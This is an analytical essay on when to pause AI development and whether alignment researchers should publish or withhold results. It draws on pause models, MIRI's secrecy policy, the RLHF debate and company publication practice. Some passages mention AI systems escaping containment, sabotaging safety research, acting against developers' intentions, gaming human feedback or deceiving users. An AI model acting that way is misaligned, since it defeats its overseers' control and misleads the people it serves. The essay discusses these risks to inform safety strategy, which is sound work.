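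Some opponents of a pause make the stronger claim that alignment research stagnates without increasingly capable models. Researchers improve their methods by trying them and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would limit them to models whose problems they may already have largely solved. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory and small experiments. The opponents think much of this work turned out to be irrelevant to modern AI.

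The history gives the claim some support, but the field was also much smaller then, so the lack of capable models was not the only thing holding it back. The claim is also a weaker argument against a pause today than against one in 2023, because researchers would probably learn a lot from existing models before they ran out of useful experiments. Theorists such as Soares think the most important work does not depend on new models.

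Even partial stagnation would make a pause less valuable. If researchers' productivity in Gan's model halved every six months because they were studying the same AI, a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to about 56% instead of 40%. If they learned nothing, m would be zero and the pause would only add exposure.

Bostrom's second model includes the advantage of studying advanced systems. He expects moderate safety progress until AGI exists, then a "safety windfall" when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then increasingly slow. The best pause in this model usually comes after AGI exists but before developers deploy it widely, and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, reaching AGI sooner is worthwhile because the windfall then starts earlier.

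Gan tests when waiting helps by comparing 12-month pauses that start at different points in takeoff. During each pause, computing power moves from capabilities research to safety research. He varies how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves, and how much knowledge from the first models still applies to the last ones.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
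|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a real difference only if stronger AI makes research more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. Even then, the gain is about three percentage points. The best time to start is month 9.2, when capability has covered less than a fifth of its range because it rises slowly at first in this model. Gan's results therefore give little support to waiting until AI is close to its most dangerous level.

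Gan and Bostrom disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how dangerous an advanced system is during the pause. In Gan's model, people are already using the AI, and it may act against its developers' intentions at any time. Bostrom imagines researchers studying it in a restricted environment before wide deployment, so most of the danger comes later. His late pause looks attractive if developers can keep the system contained, but Gan's warning applies if it can escape or sabotage the research. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he recommends shorter waits if systems close to AGI make the world more dangerous.

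The AI Futures Project would also like most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI can help with alignment and governance, but it does not recommend waiting until then. It is confident that governments should start slowing progress aggressively roughly when AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about how useful an aggressive slowdown would be today, though all of them favour a moderate trial. A government that plans to act later might change its mind, or might recognise that AI has fully automated coding only after AI has passed more dangerous milestones.

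Bostrom worries that people could decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse another one when it would help more. A trial slowdown is less likely to have this effect than a full stop, and it would give regulators practice.

Gan also compared policies under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered the risk under all ten. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers cut the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points. Forcing developers to use older AI for their research, a policy that causes most of its delay late in takeoff, did anything from cutting the risk by 36 points to raising it by 12. Someone who doesn't know which assumptions are true has good reason to prefer the early policies.

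### Delaying a project or delaying the danger date

All these calculations assume that a month of delay postpones dangerous AI by a month. Delaying one project may postpone it by much less. Anthropic recently put off the main training run for its next model by six weeks, but continued its other research. Lifland reports that his group modelled this delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate.

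The effect is small because training runs are only part of what determines progress. During the six weeks, researchers can look for better training methods and test them in smaller experiments, so the model they eventually train may be better than it would have been without the delay. Other companies can also continue as before. The delay may still help Anthropic make that model safer, which is a separate benefit.

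Under Gan's formula, a six-week pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk by about four percentage points if it postponed everything that followed by six weeks. A delay of two to three days would lower it by about a quarter of a point.

Under a waiting period, developers may train a new model immediately but must wait a set time before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland's group expects that keeping this wait in place throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

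The six-week delay happens once, whereas the waiting period affects every new model. Research always relies on AI that is at least two weeks old, which slows development of the next model, and that model must then wait two weeks too. The later milestone moves further, probably because two weeks matter more once AI is improving very quickly. Amodei has proposed a legally required waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group thinks this would postpone the earlier milestone by about two months and the later one by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

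In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates that halving the share of computing power used for capabilities research, from 50% to 25%, would extend takeoff from 18 months to only 22. The delay is small because speed does not fall in proportion to computing power, and the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

Competition weakens the effect further. If one of three companies slows down in that model, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. A common limit chosen to serve the three companies' joint interests would stretch takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75% to about 4%. Those figures come from the same invented scenario, but in any race the danger date depends on the fastest developer.

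Even a pause that everyone obeys may postpone the danger date by less than the pause's length. Chips and better algorithms can accumulate meanwhile and let developers catch up, a problem known as overhang. The calculation that cut the risk from 75% to 40% excludes overhang by assuming that computing power does not grow during the pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months, and developers used their normal share of it afterwards, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months.

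Catching up is not always harmful. In Gan's scenario, such a pause would lower the risk by almost five percentage points even if researchers learned nothing from it, because developers would spend less time with the most dangerous systems before takeoff ended. But if haste makes each advance more dangerous, catching up could cancel the benefit or raise the risk.

The AI Futures Project worries most about overhang under a long international agreement, because unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A government could reduce the danger by limiting chip production during a pause, or by restricting the share of computing power that developers may use for capabilities research afterward. In Gan's scenario, cutting that share from half to an eighth after a 12-month pause would preserve the full year of delay.

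## What each model implies for publishing or withholding research

Publishing a result can bring the danger date forward, just as a pause can postpone it. How far the date moves depends on when each field would have had the result anyway. The two colleagues who disagreed about their method for catching AI agents' mistakes left this out of their argument.

Suppose a research group has a method that cuts a twelve-month project to eight months, so a team using it works 50% faster. Suppose also that AI companies would discover the method on their own in six months. If the group publishes now, capabilities researchers will do nine months' work in those six months. The extra three months' work would have taken them two months at the faster speed, so the danger date moves two months closer. If the companies would have kept their discovery secret, and alignment researchers elsewhere would have needed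 18 months to find the method, the same calculation shows that publishing saves alignment six months.

If a method speeds up a field by a fraction g, and the field would otherwise get the method r months later, publishing it saves the field r × g/(1 + g) months.

### One result under each model

If all the work is parallel, the group should publish whenever publishing saves alignment more time than it saves capabilities research. In this example, publishing improves alignment's position by four months.

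If a serial floor determines when alignment will be ready, and the method speeds up only parallel work, publishing it won't make alignment ready any sooner. The danger date would still come two months earlier, so the group should withhold the method. Publishing would make sense only if it shortened the serial work by more than two months, perhaps because slow checking was delaying a project that later research depended on.

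In a gradual-harm model, the group has to weigh the protection gained against the hazard added. Gan's formula for the value of a month's delay, mA − w, also works in reverse. Here m is a month's safety learning, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the month's added exposure to existing AI. Bringing capabilities forward by c months therefore costs about c(mA − w). A result that is worth k months of ordinary safety research saves about kmA, so publishing it reduces the total hazard if

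k > c × (1 − w/(mA)).

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, the expression in brackets is 0.98, so the rule is almost the same as comparing the time saved. By month 15 it is 0.43, because the world now gains something from leaving a dangerous stage sooner. After month 15.9 it is negative, so publishing would help even if alignment researchers learned nothing. These figures come from Gan's invented scenario, but the rule applies more widely.

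The table compares the method with a weaker result that saves only one month of alignment work. Both save only parallel work, and both bring capabilities forward by two months.

| Model | Method that saves alignment six months | Result that saves alignment one month |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, all work parallel | Publish | Withhold |
| Deadline, serial floor decides | Withhold | Withhold |
| Gradual harm, start of takeoff | Publish | Withhold |
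| Gradual harm, month 15 of takeoff | Publish | Publish |

### "It helps alignment more than capabilities"

Soares rejects the common defence that a piece of work produces, for example, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress, because he thinks such work usually gives up serial time for parallel progress. He makes an exception for some theoretical research, which he thinks is more serial than most alignment work. He also thinks that a theory good enough to boost capabilities would probably solve a large part of alignment. Even then, he wants researchers to avoid publishing large advances that would bring AGI closer. He expects that publishing a mainstream idea will probably bring AGI only slightly closer, because somebody else will probably have the idea within months or a few years. An unusual idea is less likely to matter to capabilities, but could bring AGI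 much closer if it does.

The best defence of the argument is that nobody knows whether serial work is the bottleneck. Let q be the probability that it is. Publishing the checking method saves alignment six months with probability 1 − q and loses two months either way, so on average it helps if q is below two-thirds. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Soares is right should therefore publish. But if the method saved alignment just 2.2 months, a 10% chance that he was right would be enough to justify withholding it. His objection is therefore much weaker when researchers can show that publishing gives alignment a large advantage rather than a slight one.

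### Rediscovery and leaks

Publishing a result that capabilities researchers would soon find anyway does little harm, but it may also do little good. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), a forum post that criticises withholding, said he prefers to keep some ideas to himself because, if they are right, people will have to discover them to build AGI, and somebody will publish them. Until then, he can think privately about the alignment work that depends on them, and afterwards he can discuss it openly. This is sensible if that work is quick. If it needs ten years of serial research by other people, waiting for somebody else to publish could leave too little time to finish it.

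A group can also delay publication. If the group with the checking method waited six months, capabilities researchers would already have the method, so publication would no longer speed them up. Alignment researchers would still get it a year earlier than they would have on their own, which would save them four months. Immediate publication would save them six months but bring the danger date two months closer. In the parallel model, the two choices are equally good. If serial work is the bottleneck, waiting is better because it doesn't bring the danger date closer. However, the group may struggle to tell when capabilities researchers have the method, since companies may not announce what they have found.

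Sharing the method privately with other alignment researchers could recover the lost two months, but every extra person makes a leak more likely. If each person has an independent 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that nobody does is 67% for 20 people and under 2% for 200. A small team can therefore keep the method secret, but a field of about 600 people probably can't.

Large companies also have trouble keeping information secret. thezvi's *AI #162* reports that in a single week in spring 2026, the public learned that Anthropic had an unreleased model called Mythos, and the full source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, leaked. Anthropic presumably had strong commercial reasons to protect both, though neither was an alignment result.

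### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares, then executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

MIRI was trying to make basic concepts such as "optimization" precise enough for alignment research, and Soares could not predict what else those concepts might make possible. They might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, but does not make computers any faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Or they might be more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central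 to discovering the methods that can. He was much less sure that sharing ideas of that kind would help.

The risk also depended on how far away AGI was. If existing methods were about to produce it, new concepts would have little time to influence capabilities research and would mainly be useful for aligning the resulting systems. Soares thought AGI might be that close but did not want a policy that was safe only if it was.

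Soares also expected secrecy to make the research faster. Researchers had told MIRI that they avoided certain ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether publishing them would be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares believed that clarifying the concepts was serial work, so the policy could make sense even under a binding serial floor, as long as it shortened that work. He saw little value in sharing early ideas that outsiders mostly misunderstood.

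Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere would not be able to build on its work. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to use it and the more likely someone would be to duplicate it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the policy partly because it would show what happens when a research group stops publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons.

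Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research that had motivated the policy had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. He did not know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or the way MIRI had carried out the work. Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, though it published some, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty. In 2023, MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

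The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because most ambitious theoretical projects fail and nobody knows how this one would have gone in public. Thomas Kwa, who worked with Soares at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, gives more direct evidence in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares mentored Kwa's team but withheld most of his detailed ideas from it because he considered those ideas too close to capabilities insights. He thought the team could do good work without them if it was good at research, and that its chances of success were too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

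The team needed Soares's permission to share anything he had told them. They were there to learn his way of thinking, so they could not easily tell which of their ideas came from him. Working this out would have taken a long conversation each time, which gave them good reason to share nothing. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, he pointed out many problems with the project. Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard these criticisms earlier.

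Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares, and he was not sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have saved the project. But his account shows how secrecy can lengthen serial work. If a team takes six months to learn that it is asking the wrong question, everything that depends on the answer is six months late. Kwa thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked in public until it had impressive results, then become secretive.

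Other researchers also lost the chance to learn from MIRI's mistakes. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or why it had failed. Suppose five groups each explore the same ten dead ends and spend two months on each one. That takes 100 group-months in total. They could have saved 80 of them by dividing the ideas among themselves and publishing their failures. A failed approach to alignment is also unlikely to help anybody build a more capable system, so publishing it should usually be safe.

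### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and companies later used it in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people concerned about AI risk think he and his colleagues did more for capabilities than for alignment.

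Christiano (2023) defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks researchers can make little progress on harder alignment problems until someone has put the basic solutions into practice. For example, a model trained with RLHF might learn to give answers that only look good. Researchers can argue about this in theory, but they learn more by training a model with RLHF and studying how it fails. RLHF also shares technical ingredients with several more ambitious proposals, such as "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

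Soares could accept part of this argument. If harder alignment work had to wait for RLHF, then developing RLHF sooner may have saved alignment time that extra staff could not. That is a much better defence of RLHF than counting units of progress, but it depends on whether training on human judgments can work for powerful AI. Christiano admits that if it cannot, most of the benefits he lists are not real.

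Christiano thinks the downside of his work on RLHF was small, because other methods, such as training a model to imitate good examples, worked nearly as well at the time. He also thinks somebody else would have developed RLHF as it became more useful, noting that the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days.

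A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that to RLHF. Christiano replied that people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they had not noticed how good language models already were.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic thought total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. The critic thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and multiplied its effect by three to five. Applying that multiplier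 to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks.

Christiano and the critic still disagreed about how much of this to blame on RLHF. The critic pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot from early 2023 that he considered too badly behaved to sell. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the best alternative to RLHF. If that guess is right, Sydney is evidence that the alternatives were not nearly as good as Christiano thought.

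If the higher figure is right and RLHF accounts for all of it, publishing was still worthwhile in the parallel model as long as it saved alignment research more than ten weeks. Neither of them estimated how much time it saved.

### Does early progress compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano, calls for much stronger evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. It argues that "others would have done it anyway" is a dangerous excuse, because few people worked at the frontier of AI before ChatGPT and even obvious ideas could go unused. For example, for a few years, only a small circle of people knew that asking a model to reason step by step made it more capable. The small effects would also add up if every alignment researcher accepted the excuse. A hundred people who each brought AGI three days closer would take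 most of a year away from alignment research. However, Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, so few other alignment researchers are likely to have had as large an effect.

The reply also argues that a small advance has large consequences later because progress compounds. A commenter answered that this is wrong if capabilities grow exponentially, as they do in the post's own graph. Suppose capabilities double every year and a new result raises them by 10%. Every later level then arrives about 50 days sooner, whether it was two years away or 20, even though the extra capability keeps growing.

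Another commenter suggested that the argument might work if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square of capability, perhaps because better AI speeds up AI research. Capability then grows without limit as a certain date approaches, and a 10% increase in capability removes one-eleventh of the time left until that date. That is about 22 months if the date is 20 years away, but about two months if it is two years away. Early publications could do much more damage than their authors expect, but only if growth is faster than exponential, an assumption the post did not defend.

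Christiano also argues that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. If AI looked as good today as it would otherwise look in a year, he thinks AGI might arrive only half a year sooner, because computing power, investment and the training of new researchers take time and would speed up by less than a year. Alignment researchers would lose a year of work now but get half a year back later. There would be no net loss if later time were twice as valuable because researchers could study more dangerous systems and more people would take the problem seriously.

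This exchange is attractive for experimental work but not for the theoretical work that concerns Soares. If a theorist needs 25 years to develop a new way of thinking, a year near the end is worth no more than a year now, so the exchange only loses half a year. The half-year figure is also uncertain. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, replied that large advances did not seem to slow later progress in its preliminary data on AI and other technologies. He warned that the data were limited and the analysis was not rigorous.

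Christiano did not argue for speeding up AI in general. He thought faster progress probably went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, though it was less harmful than people would expect if they ignored the later slowdown.

### Publishing interpretability research

Developers can use interpretability findings to make models more capable. Soares supports the research but does not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. In a passage quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, he encourages researchers to keep their work private if they learn something that could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis suggest that researchers choose safer topics where they can and consider sharing risky results only with selected people.

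*I Would Have Solved Alignment* objects that this kind of caution slows AI only slightly and seriously damages alignment research. Researchers avoid promising topics, talk to one another less freely and lose contact with the people who build the most advanced systems. Losing that contact matters especially in a deadline model, because an alignment method cannot prevent a catastrophe if the developers who need it have never heard of it. A researcher could show it to them privately, but those developers are also the people most able to use it to advance capabilities.

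Publishing interpretability research probably becomes more dangerous as interpretability improves. A reader of Soares's work imagined a tool that could reveal the algorithms inside a large model. Somebody might use it to find an early form of general problem-solving that developers could easily strengthen. Whoever found it could keep it secret, but if the tool were already public, every AI company could look for it too. Researchers would have to consider such uses before releasing the tool. But the tool might also make alignment much easier, so its power alone does not settle whether to publish it.

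For most current work, deciding about each result separately seems better than following a general rule. The commenter who keeps some ideas to himself does this. He finds it stressful and does not expect to ever find out whether he decided correctly.

### What companies and safety groups do now

Many AI companies publish little research, mostly for reasons unrelated to alignment. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study in which John Ioannidis and his colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

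The study exaggerates the secrecy because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals. It also leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google. But AI companies do have good commercial reasons not to publish. They often gain little from disclosure, unlike pharmaceutical companies, which can protect published discoveries with patents. In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models and patented parts of it, but according to one researcher in the article, nobody has paid Google for it.

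Companies also disclose the least about their best models, and little about how they trained them, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as reported in Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). Anthropic sometimes restricts access to its models for safety reasons. It gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find serious security flaws, so that they could prepare their defences. But restricting a model is different from withholding research, because people can still read about what the model does even if they can't use it.

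Companies have also tried to limit what outsiders publish. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A report that an AI model deceives its users probably saves capabilities researchers little time, and it helps others notice the danger. All three risk models would usually favour publishing it, perhaps without the details of how the developer trained the AI, though a company can have good commercial reasons to remove more.

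Independent groups are often more open. Epoch AI and METR published their studies of AI's use in research, although Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. So outsiders who want to know how fast capabilities are advancing still depend partly on what the companies let them see.

Commercial secrecy also changes the decision for alignment researchers outside the companies. If companies published everything, these researchers would get the checking method after six months even if the group withheld it. Immediate publication would then save both fields two months and leave alignment's position unchanged. Publication saves alignment six months in the original example only because the companies would have kept the method secret.
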